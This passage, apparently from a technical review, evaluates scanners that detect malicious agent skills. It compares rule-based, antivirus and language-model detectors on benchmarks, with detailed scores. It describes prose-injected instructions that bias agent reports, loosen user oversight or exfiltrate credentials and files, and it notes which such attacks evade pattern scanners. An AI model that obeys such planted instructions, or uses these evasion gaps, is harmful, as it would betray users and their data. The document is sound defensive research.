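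Guo and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their detector tests. Whether a skill is malicious usually depends on whether its advertised task justifies the access and actions it requests, which can't be determined by matching a single string. Ordinary skills also give the agent a role, rules for its replies and a goal, so finding such instructions is weak evidence that a skill is malicious.

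A mismatch between task and request does not prove malice either. recipe-finder's developer may have copied a template that asked for too much. Yang and colleagues examined 345 findings in which scanners had flagged benign skills for a mismatch. In 43% of them the mismatch was real, for example because the skill asked for unnecessarily broad permissions. A reviewer who notices a mismatch has good reason to look further, but not enough evidence to call the skill malicious.

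Pattern rules can also flag harmless skills that teach security. Imagine a third skill, phishing-lessons, that teaches office staff to recognise scams. It quotes a fake prerequisite notice and explains why nobody should follow it. A rule designed to catch such notices fires on the quotation because it contains the same words. *From Instructions to Exploits* describes this problem in detecting attempts to override an agent's safety limits, since the same language occurs in quotations, explanations and warnings. Its scanner passes each match and the surrounding text to a language model, which decides whether the skill really instructs the agent to override those limits.

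### Snyk's test of Skill Defender

On 11 February 2026, Snyk reported a case in which a scanner flagged quoted attacks as real ones. Its researchers built a test skill named vercel that looked like a deployment tool for the web-hosting platform Vercel but secretly sent the name of the user's computer to a remote server. They then had Google's Gemini CLI run Skill Defender, a community scanner from ClawHub, on the installed skills. Skill Defender rated vercel clean, with no findings, but rated itself dangerous, with 20 findings, because its reference files contained the threat patterns it searches for.

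The false alarm is an example of the phishing-lessons problem in a working product. The miss is weaker evidence about prose than Snyk's article suggests. According to Snyk, the code that sent the data did not match Skill Defender's list of bad strings, so the gap was in the rules for code.

Snyk also sells a competing scanner, mcp-scan, which uses a language model to read skills, and the article recommends it. Snyk reported a result for only one test skill, which it wrote itself. The result is believable because it follows from how string lists work, but a single test cannot show how often pattern scanners fail. Snyk adds that simple pattern matching did not catch the vast majority of the critical issues in its earlier audit, but gives no figures.

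### Three causes of false alarms

Liu, Chen and colleagues studied the false alarms of Cisco's Skill Scanner by hand and traced them to three limitations of regular expressions.

- **No understanding of meaning.** The rules cannot tell a safe function from a dangerous one with a similar name, as with re.compile.
- **No distinction between types of file.** An example in the documentation that shows how to log in to a service triggers an alert for exposed credentials, and a made-up key in a test file looks like a real leak.
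- **Misreading of routine operations.** A standard command that clears a package cache in a Docker container counts as destructive, and a line that only imports a networking function counts as data theft.

Some of these are easier to fix with better tools than others. Parsing the code resolves most confusion between functions, as it did for summary.py. For ordinary software, a scanner could also check documentation less strictly than code. That would be risky for skills, because SKILL.md is both documentation and the instructions the agent follows, so the scanner would be less strict with the most important file. Routine operations are even harder to fix, because judging them requires knowing what the skill is for.

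The same team estimates that at most 1.1% of the skills Skill Scanner flagged were malicious, even assuming it caught every malicious skill. This share is low largely because malicious skills were rare. The researchers confirmed 157 among 98,380. At that rate, a scanner that caught every malicious skill would have a precision of 1.1% if it also flagged about 14% of non-malicious skills.

Yang and colleagues also found that ordinary operations set off false alarms. Of the 775 findings they examined from three scanners running on rules alone, 373 (48%) concerned access to credentials, settings or other local data. Many honest skills need such access to log in to a service or remember their own state. One scanner mistook an ordinary JavaScript function declaration for code that runs arbitrary text.

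### What a wider rule costs

One rule in Yang and colleagues' test reports network access that a skill's author has not declared, but at a severity too low to block the skill. It correctly reported a skill that uploaded customer data, and the skill still passed. Raising the severity would have stopped that skill, but it would also block many benign ones, because the rule fires on 29.3% of benign skills and 48.3% of malicious ones.

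If 1% of a registry's skills were malicious, a skill that produced a match would have about a 1.6% chance of being malicious. Blocking every match would reject nearly three in ten benign skills and still let through half of the malicious ones.

ClawHub's own rule engine blocked none of the benign skills in the test but missed most of the malicious ones. *SkillSentry* (2026) tested scanners on harmful skills with superficial changes to their instructions or code. Some scanners no longer recognised the skills. Another recognised all of them but also flagged at least 80% of the clean skills used for comparison.

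Rules can still be useful in the middle of this range if a match leads to closer review instead of an automatic block. Each false alarm then takes up a reviewer's time. A rule that flags three in ten legitimate skills would take up too much of it, but one that flags one in a thousand may be worth having even if it catches only one kind of attack.

### Templates, traces and missing facts

Defenders of pattern scanners can point out that attackers reuse their own work, so signatures do catch whole campaigns. When Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from several test collections, only 193 of the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues had gathered from the wild remained. Once someone had identified the first copy of a skill, hashes of its files could have caught the others with little effort. Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same 26 lines in all 85 skills they attributed to the brand-impersonation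 campaign mentioned earlier. They conclude that a simple check for those lines in new submissions could have stopped the campaign.

These successes are compatible with the three premises. Honest authors have no reason to publish those 26 lines together, so a scanner can recognise the campaign without judging the instructions they contain. But someone has to find the campaign first, and the signature is of little use against a later campaign written from scratch. VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus engines, recognised nearly all the malware-delivery skills in Guo and colleagues' wild sample but fewer than a fifth of those that stole data. The practical importance of language's open-endedness therefore depends on how often attackers write new text, and in early 2026 many of them republished text they already had.

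Most harmful skills eventually run code, and that code leaves traces. To steal a file, an agent must open it and send it somewhere. Rules for code and commands could match something in every malicious skill that Snyk confirmed in February.

A prose instruction leaves traces only after the agent starts work. Those traces are a good reason to watch the agent in a sandbox run, but they do little to help a pattern scanner, which reads the files beforehand.

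Some attacks may leave no useful trace even then. One skill in Yang and colleagues' test contained instructions to bias the agent's valuations of companies. An agent can do that without running an unusual command, because the harm is in the report it writes. When Guo and colleagues verified their generated skills, those with malicious code left a median of seven matching signs in the record of files, processes and network connections. For attacks made only of instructions, they had to rely mainly on a language model's judgement of what the agent wrote.

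Code rules are still needed even when a detector reads prose well. *SkillScreen* (2026) describes a detector that scores a skill's Markdown text. The paper states that harm found only in bundled code needs a separate analysis of the whole package.

The most difficult objection to using a language model instead of pattern rules is that it also judges a skill from its text, which may lack the deciding fact. Yang and colleagues describe clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for the user. A scanner blocked it for sending out its API key, the secret code that identifies an account. The key went to the ClawCall service, which had issued it, so this was an ordinary login, but sending the key to anyone else could have been theft.

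*From Instructions to Exploits* describes a PowerPoint skill whose instructions required a backup after each edit. The backup script sent the user's presentation to a third party's server. The instructions and the script could each look normal on their own. A language model can at least assess whether editing slides should involve an upload, which a rule that matches strings cannot do. But if the skill had advertised online backup, whether the upload was malicious would have depended on who controlled the server.

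Suppose two such backup skills have identical files and the same server address, but in one case an honest company owns the server and in the other a thief has since taken it over. Any reader that works only from the files, whether a rule, a language model or a person, must give both the same verdict. This is the shell-access problem applied to the whole folder instead of one line. Telling the two skills apart requires evidence from outside the skill, such as who controls the address.

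*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* describes a test involving 82 distinct malicious versions of tool servers. Of these, 52 changed what the server did but left its tool descriptions byte-for-byte identical to the originals, so no reader could have distinguished the two versions by their descriptions.

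## How much pattern scanners miss in tests

Guo and colleagues released MalSkillBench in June 2026 to measure how many malicious skills scanners miss. They tested 12 scanner set-ups on its 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. All but one of the set-ups that used only rules or signatures missed well over half of the malicious skills. The exception caught 84% of them but also flagged nearly two-thirds of the benign ones.

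### Building and checking the test skills

Most of the malicious skills are artificial. The team had 703 from the wild and 27 from the test suites of existing scanners, but most of the wild ones relied on a fake prerequisite, which made them too alike to test a scanner properly. The team therefore generated another 3,214 to cover a grid of possible attacks.

The grid combines the type of attack, the harm it does and where it sits in the skill. A code attack does its harm through a script or a block of code, a prose attack does it through the instructions, and a mixed attack needs both. Nine of the 15 kinds of harm, such as credential theft and ransomware, can come from any type of attack. The other six, such as changing the agent's goal or biasing its output, are possible only through prose. The grid has 108 combinations, and the collection has at least one working example of each.

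To produce each example, a language model took a popular, harmless skill from SkillsMP and samples of a known attack, and wrote a malicious skill with the harmless one's name and description. A coding agent then used the new skill in an isolated container, on a request that fitted its advertised purpose, while software recorded files, processes and network connections. Each skill had a list of expected signs, such as a connection to a certain domain. It passed if one of them appeared, or if a second model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged with enough confidence that the expected behaviour had occurred. A skill that failed was rewritten up to three times.

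In the end, 94.5% of the code attacks passed (1,346), as did 91.9% of the mixed attacks (568) and 75.8% of the prose attacks (1,300).

The standard for prose attacks was looser, because an attack passed if the agent either obeyed it or recognised it and refused. Counting refusals is defensible, since a skill can be malicious even if one careful agent resists it. But it means that some of the prose attacks never worked in the test, and that the collection may over-represent attacks that a language model can easily spot.

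Two reviewers checked a random sample of 300 generated skills, 100 of each type, and agreed with every label. With no errors in 100, the true error rate for each type is probably below about 3%. But the reviewers could see the intended labels and the recorded evidence, so the check was not blind.

As benign samples, Guo and colleagues used the 4,000 most downloaded ClawHub skills that had passed the registry's screening. This was a sensible choice because false alarms on popular skills affect the most users. But nobody reviewed all 4,000 by hand, and a scanner that works much like ClawHub's screening would have an advantage, because the screening had already removed the skills such a scanner was likely to flag.

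### The scores

The table lists all 12 set-ups in order of recall and classifies their methods as Guo and colleagues do. Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, and Cisco each offer a scanner that can run with or without a language model.

| Scanner set-up | Method | Recall | Benign skills flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full | Rules and model | 98.4% | 937 | 23.4% |
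| Cisco, with a model | Rules and model | 92.7% | 1,465 | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Model | 86.6% | 620 | 15.5% |
| SkillScan-Security | Rules | 84.0% | 2,542 | 63.6% |
| LLM Guard | Model | 44.6% | 1,215 | 30.4% |
| Cisco, static | Rules | 35.6% | 384 | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 82 | 2.1% |
| Sentry, static | Rules | 28.7% | 548 | 13.7% |
| VirusTotal | Antivirus engines | 21.6% | 4 | 0.1% |
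| Panguard, static | Rules | 18.6% | 229 | 5.7% |
| SkillScan | Rules | 14.5% | 244 | 6.1% |
| Skill Security Scan | Rules | 8.7% | 858 | 21.5% |

Snyk's scanner runs as a remote service with closed internals, so its classification as rule-based is hard to check.

If a scanner flagged skills at random, its recall would equal its false-positive rate, so the gap between the two roughly measures how well a scanner separates malicious skills from benign ones. The gap was 26 points for Cisco's static mode, 21 for VirusTotal and 20 for SkillScan-Security. SkillScan-Security caught far more malicious skills than the other two mainly because it flagged far more skills overall. Skill Security Scan did worse than chance, flagging a larger share of the benign skills than of the malicious ones.

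The three best set-ups all use a language model, and their gaps range from 56 to 75 points. But using a model is not enough by itself. LLM Guard, a tool designed to screen conversations with language models rather than skills, has a gap of only 14 points.

### Code, mixed and prose attacks

Guo and colleagues also report recall for each type of attack. These rates agree with the overall totals only if they cover the generated skills alone, so they compare attacks produced by the same process.

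| Scanner set-up | Code | Mixed | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, static | 46.9% | 72.0% | 18.7% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 99.1% | 74.8% |
| Cisco, with a model | 96.5% | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| Sentry, full | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.6% |

Cisco's static mode missed more than four in five prose attacks, and its recall was below 21% wherever the instruction appeared in the text. It did much better when a skill contained a recognisable command, catching about 70% of the skills that opened a reverse shell or ran code from a remote server.

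It caught 72% of the mixed attacks, probably because many of the generated ones download something and then run it, a sequence scanners have long had rules for. Cisco's static mode caught 77.3% of the mixed attacks that downloaded a file and executed it. Splitting the harm between text and script should make a skill harder to judge, and a split that leaves no such sequence could be much harder for a rule to detect, so the high rate may not apply to mixed attacks in general.

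Prose also lowered the recall of two of the model-assisted scanners, most of all on skills that inject biased or false content into the agent's output. AI-Infra-Guard caught 35.8% of these and Cisco with a model caught 32.1%. Sentry's full mode, the strongest detector, caught 97.6% of prose attacks and stayed above 91% for every kind of harm. These detailed results contradict the abstract of MalSkillBench, which states that the strongest detector "collapses" on prose attacks.

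The test may have favoured two of the model-assisted scanners, AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's model mode, because both ran on GPT-5.4-mini, the same model that had judged whether the prose attacks worked. Attacks that this model failed to recognise were less likely to enter the collection. The overlap cannot explain all of the model-assisted scanners' advantage over rules, because Sentry's scanner used a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and did better than both.

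### Tools made for other jobs

Guo and colleagues tested 11 existing tools on skills. Five were made for software packages and six to detect prompt injection or unsafe prompts. None had a usable balance of recall and false alarms.

GuardDog, Datadog's scanner for Python and JavaScript packages, flagged only 49 of the 4,000 benign skills but caught 15.4% of the malicious ones. Microsoft's OSSGadget caught 97.3% of the malicious skills but also flagged 3,587 benign ones. Among the prompt tools, Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged six benign skills and caught 12.9% of the malicious ones, while Attention Tracker flagged every skill.

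Bandit4Mal, a set of rules for finding malicious Python code, caught 36.2% of the malicious skills and flagged 242 benign ones, slightly better than Cisco's static mode on both counts. Bandit4Mal was not designed to read a skill's instructions, yet it matched a scanner designed for skills, which suggests that Cisco's rules for prose added little in this test.

Combining tools did not help either. The team paired each package scanner with each prompt tool. When a flag from either tool was enough, some pairs caught every malicious skill, but they also flagged nearly every benign one. When both tools had to agree, false alarms sometimes fell to zero, but those pairs caught 5% or fewer of the malicious skills. Neither tool in a pair checks whether the code fits the task the text describes, and combining their verdicts doesn't add that check.

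### Why VirusTotal does so well on wild skills

VirusTotal caught 21.6% of the malicious skills in the full collection but 87.9% of the 703 found in the wild. Snyk's scanner caught 28.7% and 77.2%, respectively. Cisco's static mode, Sentry's static mode and AI-Infra-Guard had detection rates 13 to 21 percentage points lower on the wild skills than on the full collection.

The two rankings differ less at the very top than Guo and colleagues imply by describing them as almost opposite. VirusTotal climbs from ninth place to near the top, ahead of AI-Infra-Guard, which falls to 74.0%, but two scanners beat VirusTotal on both sets. Cisco with a model caught 98.2% of the wild skills, and Sentry's full mode caught at least 92%, judging by its reported rates.

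The team attributes VirusTotal's rise to the make-up of the wild sample, in which 609 of the 703 skills deliver malware. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of those 609 but only about 13 of the other 94, including three of the 33 that stole credentials.

That explanation is incomplete, because the generated part of the collection includes another 220 skills that deliver malware, and VirusTotal's published rates imply that it caught only a handful of them. The type of harm was the same, but the wild skills led to real malware from campaigns that researchers had exposed months earlier, while the generated skills were new and probably led to nothing for which antivirus engines had signatures. This probably explains the difference, since VirusTotal was recognising particular attacks rather than malware delivery in general.

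The many duplicates among the wild skills may raise the score further, because a scanner that recognises one skill gets credit for every copy.

VirusTotal's 87.9% is a fair estimate of what share of copies of known campaigns it would stop. Its score on the rest of the collection, about 7%, is a better guide to how it would handle new attacks. That guide is imperfect because one model wrote all the generated skills and the team deliberately spread them across the grid, whereas real attackers favour whatever is easy and profitable.

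### Other test sets and newer versions

Guo and colleagues tested the latest public version of each scanner available when they finalized the collection. Developers have since updated several of the scanners, so the scores may not apply to the current versions.

Cisco's rules also had low recall in a later test. In November 2026 Yang and colleagues reported 36.1% recall and a 12.0% false-positive rate for the static mode, close to the earlier 35.6% and 9.6%. SkillScan-Security again caught about 85% of malicious skills and flagged half of the benign ones. The two tests are not fully independent, because about a third of the malicious skills in the later one came from MalSkillBench.

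False-positive rates changed more. Cisco's scanner flagged 17.8% of benign skills when Yang and colleagues ran it with the model Qwen3.6, about half the rate in the earlier test with GPT-5.4-mini. The benign skills also differed, so the better model may not explain the whole drop. The false-positive rate also depends on the cut-off. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Cisco's default mode reached a recall of 0.91 but flagged 33 of 60 benign skills.

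*When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) tested newer scanner versions only on instructions that loosen a user's oversight of the agent. Without a language model, Cisco's scanner found 2% of these instructions and NVIDIA's SkillSpector found 21%. With GPT-5.4 switched on, they found 15% and 46%.

Honest skills contain such instructions too, so the scores are low partly because the test measured something different from what the scanners are designed to detect. When the researchers asked the same model directly about loosened oversight, instead of asking whether the skill was malicious, its F1 score was 0.65, compared with 0.36 for the best scanner set-up. Newer versions still miss many instructions written in prose, but some of those misses are due to the question in the scanner's prompt.

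### Learning from words instead of writing rules

Instead of relying on handwritten pattern rules, a program can learn from labelled examples which words tend to appear in malicious skills, which might help it handle varied phrasing. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on a collection that merges 13 public sources, including the similarly named but separate MalSkillBench. After duplicates and skills with contradictory labels were removed, the collection contained 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills.

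Their best classifier reads only SKILL.md. It counts words and two-word phrases, giving more importance to those that are rare across the collection. During training it learns a weight for each word or phrase, positive if it suggests the skill is malicious and negative if it suggests it is not. For a new skill, it adds up the weighted counts and flags the skill if the total is above zero. Word order beyond neighbouring pairs makes no difference.

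The team first split the collection at random, so the classifier trained on some skills from nearly every source and was tested on others from the same sources. The team then repeated the test with three whole sources held back from training.

| Test skills | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 1,448 of 1,501 (96.5%) | 42 of 447 (9.4%) |
| Three unseen sources | 802 of 839 (95.6%) | 340 of 545 (62.4%) |

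The classifier flagged more than four-fifths of all skills from new sources, malicious or not, so recall alone overstates how well it handles them. For example, a benign skill for building part of a website with the Wix platform scored −0.36 and passed when the training data included other skills from the same source. Without those skills in the training data, the same text scored +0.51 and the classifier called it malicious.

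Wang and colleagues checked several simple explanations. Preventing structurally similar malicious skills from appearing in both the training and test sets made little difference, so the good results on the random selection did not come mainly from memorised templates. Deleting stock phrases left by the programs that generated some skills did not lower the 62.4% either. Training and testing on equal numbers of malicious and benign skills helped more, but the classifier still flagged 43.3% of benign skills from unseen sources.

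The false-positive rate depends heavily on where the skills come from. One collection supplied 455 of the 545 benign test skills and produced 293 of the 340 false alarms. When the team held back one source at a time, the rate ranged from 50% to 93% across the four sources that had both kinds of skill. The overall rate of 62.4% therefore doesn't predict the rate for any particular registry, but false alarms were common in all four sources.

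The classifier had learned how the skills in its training sources were worded, and much of that wording was unrelated to malice. More varied benign examples would probably reduce the false alarms, but the classifier still couldn't distinguish the site-deploy skill's request for shell access from recipe-finder's, except by guessing from the surrounding words.

Two ready-made scanners had the opposite problem on the same SKILL.md files and flagged very little. Without a language model, Cisco's scanner caught 6.4% of the malicious skills in the whole collection and SkillSpector caught 3.3%, and both flagged fewer than 1% of the benign ones. A third scanner, SkillFortify, caught 56.6% but also flagged 45.1% of the benign skills. Cisco's result is far below its 35.6% on MalSkillBench, probably in large part because this test left out the bundled scripts. That fits the other evidence that its static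 mode depends on finding suspicious code.

### The same scores in a registry of 10,000 skills

Half of the skills in MalSkillBench are malicious, a far higher share than in any real registry. Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills, of which 100 (1%) are malicious and 9,900 are benign. If each scanner keeps its recall and false-positive rate from MalSkillBench, the results look like this.

| Scanner set-up | Malicious skills caught | Malicious skills missed | False alarms | Precision |
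|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 22 | 78 | 10 | 69% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 29 | 71 | 203 | 12% |
| Cisco, static | 36 | 64 | 950 | 3.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 87 | 13 | 1,535 | 5.3% |
| Sentry, full | 98 | 2 | 2,319 | 4.1% |

Cisco's static mode, for example, would be right in only 36 of its 986 flags. In the original test its precision was 78.5%.

Sentry's full mode has almost the same precision as Cisco's static mode but misses far fewer malicious skills. With Sentry, reviewers would have to open about 2,400 skills and could find nearly all the malicious ones. With Cisco's rules, they would open about 1,000, and 64 malicious skills would remain unflagged in the registry. VirusTotal would give them only about 32 skills to check, most of them malicious, but would miss 78. A registry could reasonably immediately block what VirusTotal flags and send Sentry's much longer list to a slower review.

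These figures assume that the rates carry over to a real registry, which is doubtful. VirusTotal's precision depends on four false alarms in 4,000 skills. Given sampling error alone, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.03% to 0.26%, which would put precision between 89% and 46%. If the malicious skills were mostly copies of known campaigns, VirusTotal would catch nearly 90 of the 100 instead of 22.

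The choice of benign skills matters just as much. The 4,000 in the test were popular and had passed a screening, while most skills in a registry have few users. The test doesn't show whether less popular skills would cause fewer false alarms because they are simpler, or more because they are carelessly written.

The share of malicious skills may also be lower than 1%. ESET reported about 0.3% for the first half of 2026. At that share, VirusTotal's precision would fall to 39% and the precision of Sentry's full mode to about 1.2%, even if their detection and false-positive rates stayed the same.

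*SkillsMetric* (2026) suggests which skills end up on such a list. Its static scoring system rated the SKILL.md files of 138,133 real skills and flagged 2,414 (1.75%). The researchers read the highest-scoring ones and found that most were legitimate security tools, such as antivirus scanners and skills for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). Such tools have to contain the commands and file paths that the rules were looking for.

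## Review by a language model

A language model can compare a skill's instructions to the agent with what the skill is supposed to do. Some scanners send every skill to a large commercial model, which costs up to about a cent per skill, while others use a small model that runs on part of one graphics processor.

### One review, step by step

Suppose someone submits this harmless skill to a registry.

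```
---
name: meal-planner
description: Suggests a week of dinners from the ingredients the user has at home.
---
1. Ask the user which ingredients they have.
2. Read the user's calendar for the next seven days.
3. Suggest a dinner for each evening and list any missing ingredients.
```

The description does not mention the calendar. The author probably wanted to plan around evenings out and forgot to say so.

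*Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that gives the model SKILL.md and any supporting documents that contain instructions, while separate checks cover the scripts. The scanner prompts the model to treat these files as untrusted text and not to follow them. The model also has no tools, so it could not run a command or open a file even if text in the skill led it to try.

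The model then works out which content controls each action, whether the action exceeds what the user authorised, and whether a safeguard or permission covers it. It also checks whether a sentence is a real instruction or, as in the phishing-lessons skill, a quoted example of what to avoid.

For meal-planner, the model's answer might look like this:

```
purpose: suggest dinners from ingredients at home
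action: read the user's calendar for seven days
evidence: "Read the user's calendar for the next seven days."
explained by the purpose: no
sent to anyone else: no
```

An ordinary program turns the answer into a verdict. In Gandhi and colleagues' scanner, a finding must fit one of seven kinds of behaviour, such as disclosing sensitive data or bypassing the user's approval. It must also include an explanation of the violation and an exact quotation that proves it. A validation step then checks the finding against the source. Under these rules meal-planner would probably pass, because it doesn't send the calendar to anyone. A stricter registry could use the same answer to hold the skill until its author mentions the calendar in the description.

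### A single model as judge

In the simplest design, one model reads SKILL.md and gives a verdict. *SkillScreen* compares four chat models used this way with its own trained detector. The prompt defined malicious behaviour, distinguished it from authorised development and security work, and asked for a yes-or-no verdict and a probability. A skill counted as malicious if the probability was at least 0.5.

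The test skills came from MaliciousSkillBench, the merged collection described in the previous section. One set had 1,500 malicious skills whose structures did not appear in the training data, along with 447 benign ones. The other had 839 malicious and 545 benign skills from three sources absent from training.

| Detector | Recall, new structures | False-positive rate | Recall, new sources | False-positive rate |
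|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.1% | 0.7% | 42.8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with eight labelled examples | 87.9% | 2.5% | 60.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 71.1% | 1.3% | 33.7% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.9% | 2.9% | 28.8% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.3% | 2.5% | 23.0% | 0.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 68.1% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 21.3% |
| SkillScreen | 95.6% | 3.3% | 97.3% | 36.0% |

Apart from Grok 4.3, the chat models rarely flagged a benign skill but missed many malicious ones. Labelled examples helped GPT-5.5 much more than extra reasoning did. Some of the misses were unavoidable because several malicious skills showed no sign of harm in SKILL.md. On MalSkillBench, the scanners that combined a model with rules missed few malicious skills but raised many false alarms.

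On the first test set, lowering the cut-off until recall reached 99% meant flagging at least 87% of the benign skills. The cut-off moves in coarse steps because each chat model's probabilities took only 13 to 60 distinct values.

The smaller chat models cost $0.80 to $1.20 per 1,000 skills, while GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 cost $4.30 to $8.80. At the highest rate, one pass would cost about $750 for ClawHub's roughly 85,000 skills and about $35,000 for SkillsMP's four million.

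### A cheap filter before the model

A scanner can save money by sending only some skills to the model. SkillSieve, a scanner by Hou and Yang, runs static checks first and sends a language model only the skills that score above a threshold. A jury of several models then reviews any skills the first model rates as high risk.

Gandhi and colleagues point out that the later stages cannot catch a malicious skill that the filter has missed. If the static checks catch 60% of malicious skills, the whole scanner can catch at most 60%, however good its models are. A filter made of pattern rules therefore limits how many prose attacks reach the model.

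On 556 cases from SkillTrustBench, another labelled collection, SkillSieve had a recall of 55.4% and a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Gandhi and colleagues' own scanner, whose model review doesn't depend on the static findings, had a recall of 95.9% and a false-positive rate of 4.2%. The two scanners differ in other ways too, so the filter may not account for the whole gap.

### Locate-and-Judge

Locate-and-Judge, the detector in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, filters passages instead of whole skills. It checks every skill, but passes the judge only the five passages from each that receive the most attention from a small language model.

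Attention is the set of weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token as it processes text. The detector splits a skill into headings, paragraphs, list items and code blocks. A model with half a billion parameters then processes the whole skill, with a prompt to understand the skill's operational instructions. The prompt doesn't include a request to judge whether the skill is malicious.

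The detector calculates *A*ᵢ, the average attention that token *i* receives from the end of the prompt, across the model's last four layers. The score of a passage *s* is the sum over its tokens:

score(*s*) = Σ *A*ᵢ, for every token *i* in *s*.

The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads the five highest-scoring passages with a little surrounding text. If any of its ratings passes a threshold, the detector flags the skill.

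The method assumes that an instruction must attract a model's attention before an agent will follow it. This is plausible, but the small model that measures attention is not the model that will run the skill. In a laboratory test with 21 malicious skills, the harmful passage ranked among the top five passages in 18 cases and the top ten in 20. The judge flagged only 11 skills when it saw five passages, and 10 when it saw every passage. The locator therefore worked better than the judge, though each skill accounts for almost five percentage points in a test this small.

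The team then scanned 134,934 skills from LobeHub, ClawHub and skills.sh. The judge read an average of 660 tokens per skill, for an estimated total of $34. Reading the skills in full would have taken an average of 1,878 tokens each and cost about $76. The abstract claims an order-of-magnitude saving, but these estimates show a saving of just over half, not counting the cost of running the small model.

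Two of the researchers reviewed 359 skills flagged by Locate-and-Judge or by the same judge reading the full text. They confirmed 131 as malicious. Of these, 82 were hidden, meaning they posed as ordinary tools, including one that offered a secure backup of the user's credentials but uploaded private keys. The other 49 were openly malicious, some even in their names.

| Type of malicious skill | Confirmed | Found by Locate-and-Judge | Found by reading the full text |
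|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 49 | 41 | 44 |
| Hidden | 82 | 68 | 37 |
| Total | 131 | 109 | 81 |

Locate-and-Judge found nearly twice as many hidden malicious skills as the full-text review, probably because long stretches of harmless documentation made the payload harder for the judge to detect. Only the full-text review found the other 14. Running both would have found all 131 for about $110.

The reported precision of 83% warrants more caution because it excludes 80 offensive security tools and 121 skills on which the reviewers could not agree. If none of those were malicious, precision would be about 36%. True recall is unknown because nobody reviewed the skills that neither method flagged.

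### SkillScreen's compact model

SkillScreen uses a model with two billion parameters, small enough to run locally. The model receives the text of SKILL.md and the fixed statement "This AI agent skill is malicious." It rates whether the text supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither. If *z*ₑ, *z*𝒸 and *z*ₙ are its raw ratings for those three options, the score is

score = exp(*z*ₑ) / (exp(*z*ₑ) + exp(*z*𝒸) + exp(*z*ₙ)).

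The model was trained on 6,814 labelled skills for the test on new attack structures and 7,510 for the test on new sources. Because it produces a continuous score instead of a written answer, a registry can choose almost any balance between missed attacks and false alarms. At 99% recall, SkillScreen flagged 22.6% of benign skills in the first test and 50.5% in the second, while the word-counting classifier flagged 45.6% and 82.2%.

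In practice, a registry has to set the cut-off before it sees new skills. Cut-offs chosen in advance for 99% recall flagged 56% to 64% of the benign skills from new sources. One of those sources contained 90 benign skills and 90 malicious ones built from the same template, with only the commands changed. SkillScreen flagged all 180, while GPT-5.5 flagged none of the benign ones. Like the word-based classifier, SkillScreen had partly learned what its training sources looked like. *SkillScreen* suggests that adding benign skills from more sources might help.

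SkillScreen scores 1,000 skills in about four and a half minutes on part of one graphics processor, so scoring all of ClawHub would take between six and seven hours. If 1% of skills were malicious and SkillScreen were set to catch 99% of them, only 4.5% of the skills it flagged would be malicious, even with the lower false-positive rate from the first test. A reviewer would open about 22 flagged skills to find one malicious one, so the tool is better suited to choosing skills for review than to blocking them.

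### SkillProbe's cooperating agents

*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the review among several agents. One group looks for malicious code, dangerous dependencies and unreasonable permissions, and a single vote to block a skill stops it.

Another group compares the documentation with the code. One agent lists the capabilities that the documentation declares, another lists those that the code uses, and a third compares the two lists. Each capability consists of a resource and a type of access, such as "calendar, read". If meal-planner had a script that read the calendar but its text never mentioned this, SkillProbe would report an under-declaration. An over-declaration is when the documentation declares capabilities that the code doesn't use.

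The last group looks for skills that are dangerous in combination, such as one that outputs credentials and another that sends its input to the internet. SkillProbe then approves the skill, approves it conditionally, or rejects it.

The team ran SkillProbe on the 2,500 most downloaded skills on ClawHub in March 2026. It gave 30.4% a conditional verdict, approved 59.8% with minor findings and approved 9.9% with no findings. The abstract states that over 90% of popular skills "failed to pass rigorous auditing", but that figure includes the 59.8% approved with minor findings. The audit had no labelled test set, so it cannot show how many of the findings were correct.

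The results on combined skills are also weaker than they look. Guo, Chen and colleagues linked any two risky skills that shared a type of risk, which gave 75,373 links among 499 skills, and they describe the result as one connected network. A link doesn't mean that one skill could pass harmful data to the other.

Auditing one skill took between 18.5 and 282 seconds, depending on the model. At those speeds, auditing ClawHub's 85,000 skills one after another would take from 18 days to about nine months, though a registry could run many audits at once.

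### Prose and code as one flow of data

SCS, the scanner in *From Instructions to Exploits*, uses a language model mainly to translate instructions into function calls. A parser checks the calls and returns any invalid ones to the model for correction. SCS then joins the translated instructions and the bundled scripts into a single graph of how data moves through the skill.

Besides its sensitivity level, each value in the graph has labels for how trustworthy its source is and which operations produced it. When two values combine, the result takes the lower trust level, the higher sensitivity level and the operations of both. Fixed rules then check the whole graph for dangerous flows. In the PowerPoint skill described earlier, SCS can follow the presentation from the instruction to the backup script and then to the outside server. In meal-planner, the calendar entries never reach a network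 function, so the rule against sending out sensitive data would not be triggered.

The team tested SCS with five language models on 117 malicious and 117 benign skills. It averaged 95.2% recall and 80.2% precision, which implies that it flagged about 24% of the benign skills. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard averaged 84.3% recall and flagged about 18% of the benign skills. SCS used about 59,000 tokens per skill, roughly a quarter as many as AI-Infra-Guard but far more than Locate-and-Judge sends to its judge.

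Translation still introduces errors. In a sample of 400 instruction steps, the models translated 92.5% to 94.5% correctly. If errors were independent, the translation of a ten-step skill would have roughly an even chance of containing at least one mistake, although many mistakes would not affect the verdict.

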